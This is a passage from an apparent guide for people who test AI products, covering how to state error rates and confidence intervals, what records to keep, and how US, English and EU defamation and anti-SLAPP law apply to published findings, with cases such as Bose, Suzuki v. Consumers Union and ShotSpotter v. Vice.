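| Tool A's failure rate on such questions is well above 10 per cent | Yes: its interval starts at 27 |
| Tool A fails twice as often as Tool B | Only roughly: anything from 1.3 to 2.8 times is plausible |
| Tool B is better than a Tool C that fails 40 of 200 | No: the gap is 3 points, and chance could easily produce it |
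| Tool A fails a third of the questions customers ask | No, unless the questions are a fair sample of what customers ask |

Results for small subgroups are much less certain. Westlaw hallucinated on 7 of the 20 bar exam questions in the Stanford study, or 35 per cent, but the confidence interval runs from about 18 to 57 per cent, so a headline about those questions alone would have been hard to defend. The researchers published counts for such subgroups and warned that the subgroups were too small for meaningful error estimates.

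The interval covers only chance variation in which questions were sampled. It doesn't account for unrepresentative questions, marking errors or a later update to the product, and a larger sample won't fix any of these. With 2,000 questions, the interval for Tool A would shrink to about four points, but a vendor could still say that its customers never ask such questions.

### The record to keep

An evaluator should keep enough evidence to answer the objections a vendor is likely to raise. The same evidence can also support a defence in court.

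| Record | Objection it answers |
|---|---|
| Product name, version, access route and dates of testing | "That was the wrong product" or "We have since updated it" |
| Settings, input limits and any added instructions | "Our customers don't use it that way" |
| Every question and every complete answer | "You made this up" or "You left out the good answers" |
| Repeated runs of the same question | "That was a fluke" |
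| Grading rules, with proof that they predate the test | "You changed the rules to get this result" |
| Agreement between independent graders | "That is just your opinion" |
| Errors found on recheck, and their effect on the score | "Your answer key is wrong" |

The record should identify the exact version tested. Guha and colleagues point out that the model Meta entered in Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking, differed from the one it released. Settings can matter as much as the version. When Afane and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about three states at a time instead of all fifty, 12 of 24 answers changed and accuracy rose from 66 to 83 per cent. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters per question, while Lexis+ AI accepted 5,000, so the researchers had to cut the background they gave Westlaw. Customers face the same limit, so the test is realistic, but readers need to know about it.

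Magesh and colleagues graded one answer to each question. That is enough for an overall rate, but an evaluator who plans to quote an individual failure should repeat the question and report how often the product failed.

Changes to the plan needn't ruin a test if the evaluator reports them. The Stanford team edited 15 questions after preregistration, mostly to make clear that they concerned federal courts, and published results with and without them. Without the edited questions, Westlaw's hallucination rate fell from 33 to 31 per cent and Lexis+ AI's from 17 to 16. The researchers also rechecked their hallucination marks when they added Westlaw, and this recheck raised Ask Practical Law AI's accuracy from 19 to 20 per cent. They released questions, answers and marks but held back a random half so that vendors could not train on the whole test.

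### How tests go wrong

The Stanford team drew a week of criticism for testing the wrong product. A written note of what each product is for, checked against the vendor's description, would catch most such mistakes, though other errors are harder to notice.

Leading questions can push a product towards failure. An evaluator can legitimately use them to test whether it will correct a user's mistake, provided they are reported separately, as the Stanford researchers did with their false premises. A less obvious problem is that the researchers told GPT-4 to cite cases and "not hedge unless absolutely necessary". They wanted answers comparable with those of the legal tools, but a model told not to hedge may guess more often. GPT-4's 43 per cent is therefore weaker evidence of how it behaves for an ordinary user.

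A striking output can also mislead. The first release showed Ask Practical Law AI accepting the false premise of the question "Why did Justice Ginsburg dissent in Obergefell?" Ginsburg had joined the majority in that case, which legalised same-sex marriage across the United States. When Lambert put the question to the Westlaw tool, it corrected the mistake. The example was genuine, but it didn't show how the product that most lawyers would use for such research performed. The researchers had found it before they built the test, and they rightly left it out of their figures. An evaluator can print such an example as an illustration, but should say how it was found and give the overall rate beside it.

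A product update can make a result outdated before it is published. The researchers finished testing Lexis+ AI on 22 April 2024, and LexisNexis released an upgrade later that month, weeks before the study came out. The company said the upgrade addressed many of the problems but published no comparable score to show it. Shortly before publication, an evaluator can rerun a random sample of the questions, including some the product passed. If the results have changed, the report should give both sets with their dates.

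Many evaluators now use an AI model to mark answers, because hand marking is slow and expensive. If the model wrongly fails one good answer in twenty, a test with 180 good answers and 20 bad ones will have nine false failures, and a true failure rate of 10 per cent will appear as 14.5 per cent. The Stanford team marked by hand because it did not trust language models to tell a court's ruling from its passing remarks. A cheaper safeguard is to have people mark a random sample of answers, including some the model passed, without seeing its verdicts, and to publish how often they agreed with the model.

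Human checks can fail too if the answer key is wrong. Afane and colleagues used a survey that US Department of Labor lawyers had spent months compiling. The researchers' own tool, STARA, produced 181 claims that a state had a rule not listed in the survey. The researchers checked the statutes and found that 135 of the claims were correct. An AI grader working from the survey would presumably have marked all 135 as errors.

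The correction raised STARA's accuracy from 83 to 92 per cent, but the researchers did not fully recheck the two commercial tools, whose errors were more numerous or harder to verify. In a small sample, 3 of 8 apparent errors of this kind by Lexis+ AI and 5 of 47 by Westlaw were also correct. If those proportions held throughout, Lexis+ AI would gain about two points and Westlaw four, leaving STARA well ahead. But the fair comparison uses the uncorrected scores of 83, 64 and 58 per cent, because only the researchers' own product was fully rechecked.

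## Wording the claims under US defamation law

American law protects critics of commercial products well, but much depends on exactly what they write and what they knew when they wrote it. A journalist who reported the Stanford study's 33 per cent figure as "Westlaw's AI makes up a third of its answers" would be in a weak legal position, because the study's definition of a hallucination covered much more than made-up answers.

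### What a vendor must prove

To win a defamation case in the United States, a company has to prove that the evaluator published a false statement of fact about it, was at fault in doing so and caused it harm.

The company normally has to prove that the statement is false when the subject is a matter of public concern, as the reliability of a widely sold AI product almost certainly is. Small errors don't make a statement false if its main point is right. In *ShotSpotter Inc. v. VICE Media, LLC* (2022), the Delaware Superior Court described the usual test, which is whether the published words would affect an average reader differently from the exact truth. If an evaluator reports 67 failures out of 200, readers would think the same of the product if the true number were 66, but not if it were 20.

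An opinion can't be proved false, but adding "in our opinion" to a factual claim doesn't make it an opinion, as the Supreme Court explained in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990). Readers would still take "In our opinion, the vendor faked its accuracy figures" as a claim that the vendor faked them.

For a company to win a defamation suit, readers must also be able to tell that the statement is about that company. "Chatbots give bad tax advice" identifies no company. It is easy to blame the wrong company for an AI product's error, because a bank's chatbot may run on another developer's model. If the bank's own instructions caused the error, a report that blames the model's developer is false.

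In defamation law, "publishing" a claim means communicating it to anyone other than the company it is about. A private report to that company doesn't count, but an email to one of its customers does.

A vendor claiming product disparagement must always prove a financial loss. Caffrey (1981), in *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of US, Inc*, calls it a narrow claim that protects only against "tangible and direct pecuniary loss". A sentence such as "They know the tool is broken and sell it anyway" can lead to both disparagement and defamation claims, because it attacks the product and the company's honesty.

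| | Defamation | Product disparagement |
|---|---|---|
| What the statement attacks | The company's honesty, competence or conduct | The quality of its product |
| Example | "The vendor faked its accuracy figures" | "The tool misses half of all dangerous drug interactions" |
| Proof of loss | Courts presume some harm in certain cases | The vendor must prove lost sales or extra costs |
| Fault | Actual malice if the company is a public figure, usually negligence if not | Often actual malice, but the Supreme Court has not decided |

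Lost sales can be hard to prove because customers leave for many reasons. Some states expect the company to name customers it lost, if it reasonably can. In *Vascular Solutions, Inc. v. Marine Polymer Technologies, Inc.* (2009), a maker of medical patches named no lost customers. It relied on the gap between its forecast and actual sales, and a jury awarded it $4.5 million. The First Circuit upheld the verdict but made the company choose between $2.7 million and a new trial on damages, according to FindLaw.

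### When a company must prove actual malice

Actual malice means publishing something while knowing it is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. Despite the name, it has little to do with ill will. An evaluator who detests a vendor but honestly misreads a spreadsheet has not acted with actual malice. Carelessness is not enough either, because the company must show that the publisher seriously doubted the claim or deliberately avoided learning the truth. The company also needs "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than the one in most civil cases.

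A company has to meet this standard if it is a public figure. A private company usually has to prove only negligence, meaning that the evaluator did not take reasonable care. Courts have no single test for which companies are public figures, but they consider how prominent the company is and whether it has taken part in a public debate about the subject. OpenAI and Google would almost certainly qualify in a dispute about their chatbots. A start-up with 20 customers might not, and an evaluator can't normally make it a public figure just by criticising it.

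The best-known product cases give little guidance on whether a company must prove actual malice, because the companies did not contest the point. Suzuki accepted for the purposes of its appeal that it had to, and ShotSpotter, which sells gunshot detectors, never argued that it was a private figure. An evaluator who criticises a small AI vendor shouldn't assume the same protection.

Courts also have not settled whether disparagement claims always require actual malice. The Supreme Court never had to decide because Bose did not contest the standard on appeal, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. In 2009 the First Circuit noted that the question was still open and that another appeals court had refused to require actual malice in a similar claim between competitors.

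Some judges and politicians want to abolish the rule. In mid-2026 the Supreme Court passed up a chance to reconsider it when it refused to hear the lawyer Alan Dershowitz's case against CNN. Justice Clarence Thomas repeated his objections to the rule, according to Masnick's *Supreme Court Decides Not To Destroy The First Amendment Just Yet* (2026).

### Bose and the wandering instruments

In May 1970 *Consumer Reports* reviewed 24 loudspeakers, including the Bose 901, and wrote that instruments heard through the Bose "tended to wander about the room". Bose sued for disparagement.

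The trial judge went through the review statement by statement. He treated the magazine's rating of the loudspeaker's accuracy as an opinion that nobody could prove true or false. Bose failed to prove that the remarks about its power needs, or about instruments growing to "gigantic proportions", were false. But he found that the sound had moved along the wall between the speakers, so the review's phrase "about the room" was false.

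According to the Free Speech Center's *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc. (1984)*, the engineer who ran the test wrote "around the room" in his report but testified that he had meant movement along the wall. The judge found this impossible to believe and concluded that the magazine had acted with actual malice. The judge also thought that introducing the sentence with the word "worse" showed an intention to harm.

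A second judge, Caffrey, then calculated the damages. He compared sales before and after the review and found that Bose had sold 1,098 fewer speaker systems than expected. He attributed at least three quarters of the shortfall, about 824 systems, to the false statement. At $129 profit each, Bose had lost $106,296, and he added $9,000 for the time Dr Bose had spent trying to repair the damage. He also noted that the magazine had refused to tell Bose which recordings it had used, so the company couldn't play them to customers to refute the claim. An evaluator that withholds its prompts could face the same complaint.

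In *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the magazine by six votes to three, holding that proving a statement false does not prove actual malice. The engineer had chosen his words badly and later tried to explain them away, but this didn't show that he knew they were wrong when the magazine published them. The Court also required appeals judges to examine the evidence of actual malice for themselves, which gives a publisher a second chance after losing at trial.

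*Bose* protects an evaluator who describes a real observation inaccurately. But Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*, took 13 years to win a case over $115,296 in damages that it would have avoided by writing "along the wall" instead of "about the room".

### Suzuki and the test that looked rigged

Suzuki's case against Consumers Union challenged the test itself, whereas *Bose* was about a badly worded sentence. In 1988 *Consumer Reports* rated Suzuki's small off-road car, the Samurai, "Not Acceptable" because it rolled over too easily. *Suzuki Motor Corporation v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc* (2002) describes how the testers reached that rating.

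Two professional drivers took the car through an emergency lane-change course 37 times without tipping it, and both rated it at least as highly as the other vehicles they drove that day. According to a former employee, the magazine's editorial director then said, "If you can't find someone to roll this car, I will." A senior manager who was not a test driver drove the car next, and when it tipped onto two wheels on his tenth run, an onlooker shouted "yeah!"

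The testers then designed a new course to reproduce that run. The Samurai tipped on it several times, and none of the other vehicles did. At a press conference, the manager called the new course "benign", which he later admitted was inaccurate.

Consumers Union also had supporting evidence. A staff member had already rolled the Samurai on a snowy road at 15 miles per hour. After the report appeared, seven state attorneys general sued Suzuki over its advertising, and documents from other lawsuits suggested that the company had known about the danger. But US government safety officials found that the car's rollover record was similar to that of other light utility vehicles. They also criticised the test because the result depended on the driver.

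In 1996 the magazine's anniversary issue repeated that the Samurai "easily rolls over in turns", and Suzuki sued. A trial judge dismissed the case in 2000. Two years later the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, reversed the dismissal by two votes to one. Judge Wallace Tashima wrote that a jury could find that the testers had "sought to produce a predetermined result". Consumers Union also had large debts from its new headquarters and had used the Samurai story to raise money. A financial motive can't prove actual malice on its own, but the court thought this one made the claim of rigging more believable.

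How Consumers Union responded to criticism also mattered. It had answered the government's rollover figures in detail, and the court saw nothing wrong with that, even though Suzuki disagreed with the answer. But it had never responded to the objection that the driver could influence the result. The court thought a jury could infer that Consumers Union had avoided the question because it knew what it would find.

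The court decided only that a jury should hear the evidence, not that the test was rigged. Judge Warren Ferguson dissented, arguing that the decision intruded on free expression about consumer protection and public safety. In 2003, 11 of the court's 25 judges signed a dissent from its refusal to rehear the appeal, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. The Supreme Court also declined to intervene.

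Suzuki and Consumers Union settled in 2004, before trial. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Suzuki, Consumer Reports Settle Case*, Suzuki had sought $60 million but received nothing. Consumers Union stood by its tests and issued no retraction. It agreed that readers might have misunderstood the word "easily" and that it had never meant the car rolled over easily in routine driving. A separate opinion in the case had already singled out this word, because the evidence would allow a jury to find that the car "had to be coaxed".

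People who test AI safeguards often work much as the Samurai's testers did, rewriting a prompt until the chatbot gives a dangerous answer. This is a legitimate way to look for weaknesses if the report gives the number of attempts. "The chatbot gave instructions after 40 rewritten prompts" is a fair description, while "the chatbot readily gives instructions" has the same problem as "easily". An evaluator should also be careful about repeating an old result after the vendor has challenged it, because a court may ask what the evaluator did about the challenge.

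### Ratings and scientific conclusions

Gartner, a research company that advises businesses on technology, places software vendors on a chart called the Magic Quadrant. ZL Technologies, which sold email archiving software, sued after Gartner placed it among the "Niche Players". ZL sought $132 million, according to Daily Research News Online's *Judge Rules for Gartner in Damages Case* (2009).

In *ZL Technologies, Inc. v. Gartner Group, Inc.* (2011), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of ZL's defamation suit over Gartner's ratings. Gartner's reports described the ratings as opinions, and its chart rated vendors on "ability to execute" and "completeness of vision", which nobody can measure objectively. The court also noted that Gartner had relied on conversations with customers and references supplied by vendors, with no sign that it had tested the products.

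A rating based on impressions is easy to defend as an opinion, while "Tool A failed 66 of 200 questions" is a factual claim that somebody can check. Testing still makes an evaluator safer overall, because truth is a complete defence and good records make it much harder to prove actual malice. *Bose* also suggests that a grade based on a test can be an opinion. An evaluator can therefore publish the count as a fact and a grade such as "poor" as its judgement of the count, and explain how it set the grades.

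Courts have been particularly reluctant to settle scientific disputes. In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), the maker of a lung treatment for premature babies sued over a journal article, paid for by a rival, that linked its product to more deaths than the rival's. ONY accused the researchers of leaving out important data, but not of inventing any. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, dismissed the case. It held that conclusions about a genuine scientific disagreement are not grounds for a false advertising claim if the article accurately describes its data and methods and the data are not fraudulent.

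In 2023 the Third Circuit reached a similar result in *Pacira BioSciences v. American Society of Anesthesiologists*. Pacira sued for trade libel after a medical journal published articles concluding that the company's expensive painkiller was no better than standard ones. Pacira criticised the articles' choice of studies and their statistics. The court treated the conclusions as opinions, partly because the journal had disclosed the methods to specialist readers who could judge them. More recently, a judge ruled for researchers whom a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary had sued over their work on talc, according to Law360's *Defamation Litigation Roundup*.

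An AI evaluation that publishes its questions, marking rules and limits has a good argument for the same protection. The argument is weaker for a news story that leaves out the limits, because its readers are not specialists and can't see how the researchers reached their conclusion. Neither ruling protects invented data or a false description of the test.

### When the critic is a competitor

Enigma Software and Malwarebytes both sold programs that remove malicious software. In 2016 Malwarebytes began labelling Enigma's programs "potentially unwanted" and blocking them on its customers' computers. Enigma sued, mainly for false advertising. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit ruled that the labels "malicious" and "threat" were statements of fact in this context, because a program either is or is not designed to harm a computer. It treated "potentially unwanted" as an opinion. The ruling let the case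 continue but did not decide whether the labels were false.

Competitors have less protection because US law treats much of what they write about each other's products as advertising, and a false advertising claim doesn't require actual malice. This affects AI vendors that publish benchmarks, such as Iterate.ai and Thomson Reuters.

A competitor can also create legal risk by misstating sound research. The medical patch case in the First Circuit began when a rival's marketing director used figures from a scientific article about bovine thrombin, an ingredient of the plaintiff's patch. He wrote that the thrombin carried a very high risk of serious permanent bleeding disorders in 51 per cent of patients. The article reported only that 51 per cent had developed certain antibodies, and it did not link those antibodies to complications. He admitted at trial that the article did not support even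 one case of permanent harm. A vendor that wants to advertise a rival's bad score can reduce this risk by copying the researchers' definition along with their number.

### ShotSpotter v. Vice

ShotSpotter, a company now called SoundThinking, uses microphones and software to alert police to gunfire, and its staff review the alerts. In July 2021 Vice published a story headlined "Police Are Telling ShotSpotter to Alter Evidence from Gunshot-Detecting AI". ShotSpotter sued for about $300 million over 11 statements in the story, three tweets by an editor and an exchange on a podcast.

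The Delaware Superior Court dismissed the whole case in June 2022. The headline was protected because a ShotSpotter engineer had testified that staff changed classifications "all the time" on customers' instructions. Under California law, which the court applied, a publisher may accurately report what happened in court, even if a witness was wrong. This "fair report" privilege helps a journalist who works from court records, but it wouldn't protect a statement that rests only on the journalist's own test of a chatbot.

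The editor's tweets made much stronger accusations than the story. He said police were asking ShotSpotter to "fabricate gunshots from thin air" and called this "blatant corruption". The court treated these statements as opinions because he had linked to the story or the testimony, so readers could check his interpretation. That was a generous reading, since "fabricate" sounds like a factual accusation, and another judge might have let a jury decide.

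ShotSpotter also failed to show actual malice. It argued that Vice had chosen its story in advance, omitted favourable facts and wanted to make money. The judge said these arguments would expose most news stories to accusations of malice, and that "sloppy reporting" is not recklessness. Vice had also reported that courts had admitted ShotSpotter evidence in 190 cases, a fact the company had supplied before publication.

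In December 2021, however, a judge in the same court let the voting-machine maker Dominion proceed with its lawsuit against Fox News over false claims that Dominion had rigged the 2020 election. Dominion alleged that Fox had evidence against the claims while it was broadcasting them, and that some Fox reporters had rejected them. Fox settled in 2023 for $787.5 million. An evaluator whose own results contradict its headline has the same kind of problem, though usually on a much smaller scale.

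Vice's win did not mean that every detail of its story was right. According to SoundThinking, Vice later updated the story to clarify that the jury in one case had heard a copy of a recording before the original disappeared, and has acknowledged that ShotSpotter did not change the location of the gunfire in another case. The court had considered the original passages on both cases substantially true.

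### MeetingTV and an alleged AI error

In MeetingTV's case, the AI tool at issue belonged to the publisher. In December 2025 Koi Security published a report about a Chinese hacking operation and listed a domain belonging to MeetingTV, a small videoconferencing company, as part of the operation's infrastructure. Other security companies then blocked MeetingTV's domains. Koi removed the domain from the report in February 2026 and said it had found no evidence of a connection. MeetingTV sued in March and added Palo Alto Networks as a defendant after Palo Alto bought Koi.

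MeetingTV blames Koi's AI system, Wings. MeetingTV alleges that the report relied on a nonexistent browser extension and that Koi never contacted MeetingTV before publishing, according to TechRadar's *'The false attributions were the direct product of Koi’s unsupervised reliance'*. It also claims that Koi wanted to show off its AI during talks about Koi's sale, according to SC Media's *Palo Alto Networks and Koi Security sued over alleged AI hallucinations*. But Axios' *Lawsuit accuses AI security company of publishing hallucinated findings* (2026) found no direct evidence in MeetingTV's court filings that AI had caused the error.

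The defendants have asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the report never accused MeetingTV itself of hacking and that security research needs protection from lawsuits over honest mistakes. CTech's *Palo Alto Networks and Koi Security sued over alleged AI error* quotes their description of the report as "safety research, not competitive mudslinging". Axios reports that Koi blames some of the blocking on earlier complaints about MeetingTV and on research by another security firm. No ruling on the request appears to have been published by early December 2026.

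If the court treats MeetingTV as a private figure, the company may have to prove only that Koi was negligent. The case could then depend on whether someone should have checked the AI system's findings before publication. The same question could arise for an evaluator who uses a language model to mark answers. If the model's mistakes make a published score wrong, the score is still false, but an evaluator who had checked a sample by hand could at least show reasonable care. Publishing despite knowing that the model often made mistakes might cause trouble even under the actual malice standard.

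### One finding at four strengths

Suppose a legal research tool, Tool A, answers 200 difficult questions about US federal law. Sixty-six of its answers contain a false statement or cite a source that doesn't support the claim it is cited for. Nine of those 66 cite a case that does not exist.

| Wording | Main risk |
|---|---|
| "Tool A invents law." | Readers may think this happens constantly, but fewer than 5 per cent of answers cited an invented case. |
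| "Tool A gets a third of legal questions wrong." | The sentence covers all legal questions, while the test covered only difficult federal ones. |
| "Tool A hallucinated on 33 per cent of our test questions." | Many readers will take "hallucinated" to mean "made things up", and the result has no date or version. |
| "On 3 November 2026, version 3.1 of Tool A answered 200 difficult questions on US federal law, and 66 answers contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support them." | Some of the marks may be wrong. |

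A precise claim can be riskier than a vague one. A court might treat "invents law" as a loose summary, especially if the full figures follow. "A third of legal questions" looks precise, so the vendor could try to disprove it with a fair sample of its customers' questions. If the rate on those questions is 10 per cent, the evaluator would have to explain why the sentence did not mention that the test was difficult.

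A journalist who reads only a press release may honestly believe that Tool A made up a third of its answers, but the evaluator knows from its own spreadsheet that the number of invented cases was nine. If the evaluator writes "made up a third" anyway, that spreadsheet could become the vendor's best evidence of actual malice.

The fourth version is too long for a headline, but it can go in the opening paragraphs. A shorter version such as "Legal AI tool gave false or unsupported answers to a third of test questions" keeps the most important limits and is still readable. The evaluator should also use the careful version in press releases, social media posts and interviews, because each is a separate publication.

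### Headlines, "unsafe", "fraud" and motive

A misleading headline can be defamatory even if the article is accurate, because many readers see only the headline. In 1995, a week after a jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of murder, the *National Examiner* ran the cover line "Cops think Kato did it!" about Simpson's house guest, Kato Kaelin. The story inside explained that police suspected him of perjury, not murder. The Ninth Circuit allowed Kaelin's lawsuit to proceed in 1998, partly because the story was 17 pages away from the cover. Online headlines often appear without their articles in search results and on social media.

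"Unsafe" can be an opinion or a fact, depending on the context. "We consider the chatbot unsafe for children because it gave advice on hiding an eating disorder in 12 of 50 conversations" gives readers both the judgement and the evidence for it. "The chatbot is unsafe" on its own suggests that the evaluator knows of a danger it hasn't described. If the evaluator means that the product failed a particular standard, it should name the standard.

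"Fraud" is much riskier, because it implies that someone deceived customers on purpose. In 2024, a federal judge in Oklahoma refused to dismiss the software company Miller Mendel's defamation claim against a competitor whose website accused it of patent fraud, according to MLex's *Miller Mendel patent fraud defamation claim survives motion to dismiss in US* (2024). "Lied", "faked" and "covered up" carry a similar risk. Courts sometimes treat such words as exaggeration, but an evaluator can't count on that in a sober test report.

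A bad score isn't evidence of what the vendor knew. "LexisNexis lied" would be a poor summary of the Stanford results because the company could answer that its "hallucination-free" advertisement promised only that the linked cases existed. Printing the advertisement beside the result and explaining how they differ is safer and more informative. If an internal email shows that managers knew the claim was false, the evaluator can quote it.

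A sentence can also imply why a product failed. "The company cut its safety team, and the failure rate doubled" implies that the cuts caused the increase. An evaluator who knows only the order of events should say that, and should include any other likely explanation, such as a change in the questions.

### Anti-SLAPP laws

Even a hopeless lawsuit can be expensive to defend. Anti-SLAPP laws let a court dismiss such a case early, often before the evaluator has to hand over documents or answer questions under oath. Under California's law, the evaluator must first show that the lawsuit arises from speech about a public issue. The company must then show, with evidence, that it has a realistic chance of winning. If it can't, the judge strikes the claim and normally orders the company to pay the evaluator's legal fees.

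A company that must prove actual malice therefore needs some evidence of it at the start. When the wellness company OneTaste sued Netflix over a documentary, Netflix argued that OneTaste had no such evidence. The trial court struck the complaint and OneTaste appealed, according to Loeb & Loeb's *OneTaste Incorporated v. Netflix, Inc* (2025).

The law has also helped IPVM, a website that covers security equipment. X.Labs sued IPVM for defamation after it criticised the company's claims about a device that was supposed to detect fevers during the pandemic, and the Ninth Circuit ruled for IPVM. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press welcomed the decision as support for strong anti-SLAPP laws but called the case "drawn-out", so these laws don't always end a dispute quickly.

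California's anti-SLAPP law has an exception for companies that make factual claims about a competitor's products to sell their own, so it may not protect an AI vendor that publishes a benchmark of its rivals.

Since 2020, New York law has also required companies that sue over public statements on matters of public interest to prove actual malice, even if they are not public figures. This added protection for publishers could decide a case that a small AI start-up brings against an evaluator who criticised it.

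Most states have an anti-SLAPP law, but these laws vary greatly, and some cover only statements made to government bodies or in official proceedings. At the end of 2025, about a dozen states, including Alabama and Wyoming, had no such law, and Congress had not passed a federal one.

Many disputes between an evaluator and a vendor from different states end up in federal court, where state laws allowing early dismissal of suits over speech may not fully apply. The Second Circuit held in 2020 that California's early-dismissal procedure conflicts with federal rules, and several other appeals courts have rejected similar state procedures. The Ninth Circuit still allows them, but in October 2025 it ended the right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case under California's law, according to Haynes Boone's *Ninth Circuit Eliminates Right of Immediate Appeal* (2025). An evaluator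 who loses at that stage may now have to litigate the rest of the case before an appeals court reviews the refusal.

Where no anti-SLAPP law applies, an evaluator can still ask for dismissal under the ordinary rules, as Vice did in Delaware. The judge must assume that the vendor's factual allegations are true, so the request works best when the report and its linked evidence show that the claim must fail. An evaluator that wins usually still has to pay its own lawyers.

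## How defamation law differs outside the United States

An evaluator in New York who publishes a report online can face a lawsuit wherever people read it. In *Dow Jones v. Gutnick* (2002), Joseph Gutnick, a Melbourne businessman, sued over an article on the website of the American magazine *Barron's*. Its publisher, Dow Jones, argued that publication had happened in New Jersey, where it kept its servers. Australia's High Court held that publication happened where readers downloaded the article, so Gutnick could sue in Melbourne under Australian law.

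A foreign court can hear a defamation claim even if few copies of the work were sold in its country. In 2005 an English court awarded damages to a Saudi businessman, Khalid bin Mahfouz, over a book by the American writer Rachel Ehrenfeld. No British publisher had issued the book, but customers in England had bought 23 copies online. The UK Parliament's *Defamation Act 2013* later restricted such cases. A court may now hear a claim against someone who lives outside the United Kingdom only if England and Wales is "clearly the most appropriate place" for it.

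Within the European Union, a company can sue an evaluator from another member state in the country where the company mainly does business, and claim its whole loss there. It can also sue in any other member state where people could read the report, but only for the loss it suffered in that state. Several large AI vendors run their European businesses from Ireland, so an evaluator in Berlin might have to defend a case in Dublin.

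### What a foreign judgment is worth in the United States

Ehrenfeld's case helped persuade Congress to pass the SPEECH Act (*Securing the Protection of our Enduring and Established Constitutional Heritage Act*) in 2010. It bars American courts from enforcing a foreign defamation judgment unless the winner can show either that the foreign law protected speech in that case as well as American law would have, or that an American court would also have found the publisher liable.

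The winner must also show that the foreign court had a fair basis for hearing the case by American standards. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *US Congress Passes Historic Libel Tourism Bill* (2010), foreign courts had taken cases against US publishers because of a few downloads, while American courts required the website to have targeted readers in their state.

An evaluator can defend itself abroad without giving up these protections. If it then defeats an attempt to enforce the foreign judgment in the United States, the American court will normally make the other side pay its legal fees. In *Trout Point Lodge v. Handshoe* (2013), a federal appeals court refused to enforce a Nova Scotia judgment of more than C$400,000 against a blogger in Mississippi.

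The Act can't stop the foreign lawsuit or protect money held outside the United States, so an American newspaper with a London office could still have to pay there. It also covers only defamation and similar claims, so a vendor that wins a foreign judgment for breach of a no-publication clause can try to enforce it in the United States under the ordinary rules.

### England and Wales

In 2008 the science writer Simon Singh wrote in the *Guardian* that the British Chiropractic Association "happily promotes bogus treatments" for childhood conditions such as colic and asthma. The association sued him personally. A judge ruled that his words accused the association, as a matter of fact, of knowing dishonesty. Singh said he had never meant that, but under the ruling he would have had to prove it. In 2010 the Court of Appeal decided that he had expressed an opinion about the evidence, and the association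 dropped the case. Singh had spent two years defending the column, and his case became a rallying point for the campaign that led to the 2013 Act.

Under the Act, a company can sue for defamation only if the statement has caused it serious financial loss or is likely to. The Supreme Court held in 2019 that claimants must use facts to prove the serious harm the Act requires, and can't rely only on how damaging the words sound. CMS's *Have companies lost the ability to sue for defamation?* points out that a company may struggle to show that the statement, and not some other factor, caused its loss. OpenAI would find it very hard to trace a fall in revenue to one consumer report, but a start-up that lost its main customer the day after the report came out might be able to.

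If the company gets past this stage, the law is much harder on the evaluator than in the United States, because the evaluator has to establish a defence and the company doesn't have to prove that the statement is false.

| Defence | What the evaluator must show | Example for an AI test |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | The statement is substantially true | The saved answers support the published score |
| Honest opinion | It was an opinion, it indicated its basis, and an honest person could have held it on the facts | A grade of "poor" printed beside the score |
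| Public interest | The subject was of public interest, and the evaluator reasonably believed that publishing served that interest | The score was wrong, but the evaluator had checked it carefully |
| Peer-reviewed publication | A scientific or academic journal published it after review by the editor and at least one expert | A journal article on chatbot errors |

The defence for peer-reviewed work also covers a fair and accurate summary, so a newspaper can rely on it when reporting a journal article. The defence fails if the publisher acted with malice. Much AI research first appears online before peer review, and the defence doesn't cover those versions. Many AI papers are published only at conferences, and a court might not treat conference proceedings as a journal. Another part of the Act protects fair and accurate reports of academic conferences, but it may help journalists more than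 researchers.

The public interest defence can stop applying while a statement is still online. The journalist Carole Cadwalladr successfully used it for a 2019 talk about the businessman Arron Banks, but only until official findings undermined her claim in 2020. In 2023 the Court of Appeal held her liable for the talk's continued publication after those findings. An evaluator who learns that a score is wrong should therefore correct the online version promptly.

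A report that criticises only the product may not be defamatory. The vendor would have to sue for malicious falsehood and prove that the statement was false, that the publisher acted with malice, and that the statement caused or was likely to cause financial loss. Tesla brought both kinds of claim against the BBC after the television programme *Top Gear* showed its Roadster apparently running out of charge. The programme said the car would last 55 miles on its test track, while Tesla advertised about 200 miles. The judge rejected the defamation claim because no reasonable viewer would compare hard driving on a track with ordinary driving on a road. The malicious falsehood claim also failed, largely because Tesla could not connect any real loss to the programme, and the Court of Appeal agreed in 2013. The defamation ruling should help evaluators who use deliberately hard questions, provided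 they make clear that the questions are hard.

Britain's anti-SLAPP law, part of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, provides for early dismissal of abusive lawsuits only if they concern speech about economic crime, such as fraud or money laundering. A lawsuit over a report that a chatbot gives bad tax advice would not normally qualify. A bill that would have covered other subjects lapsed at the 2024 general election, and campaigners were still asking for a general law at the end of 2025.

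### The European Union's anti-SLAPP directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1069* (2024) requires member states to protect people who speak on matters of public interest from unfounded and abusive civil lawsuits. Its introduction lists product quality and safety among those matters where they affect consumer rights, so most published tests of chatbots should qualify, though one customer's private dispute with a vendor usually would not.

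Under the EU's anti-SLAPP directive, an evaluator can ask the court to dismiss a manifestly unfounded claim early, and the vendor must provide enough support for the claim to proceed. Courts may also require the vendor to put up money for the evaluator's costs. If a lawsuit is abusive, the court can order the vendor to pay all the evaluator's reasonable legal fees and impose a penalty. Signs of abuse include an inflated claim, several lawsuits over the same matter, and threats. The directive doesn't protect an evaluator against a well-founded claim. Such protections also depend on judges being willing to use them. In Canada, despite British Columbia's anti-SLAPP law, university employee Ian Linkletter spent years in litigation with the exam-software company Proctorio.

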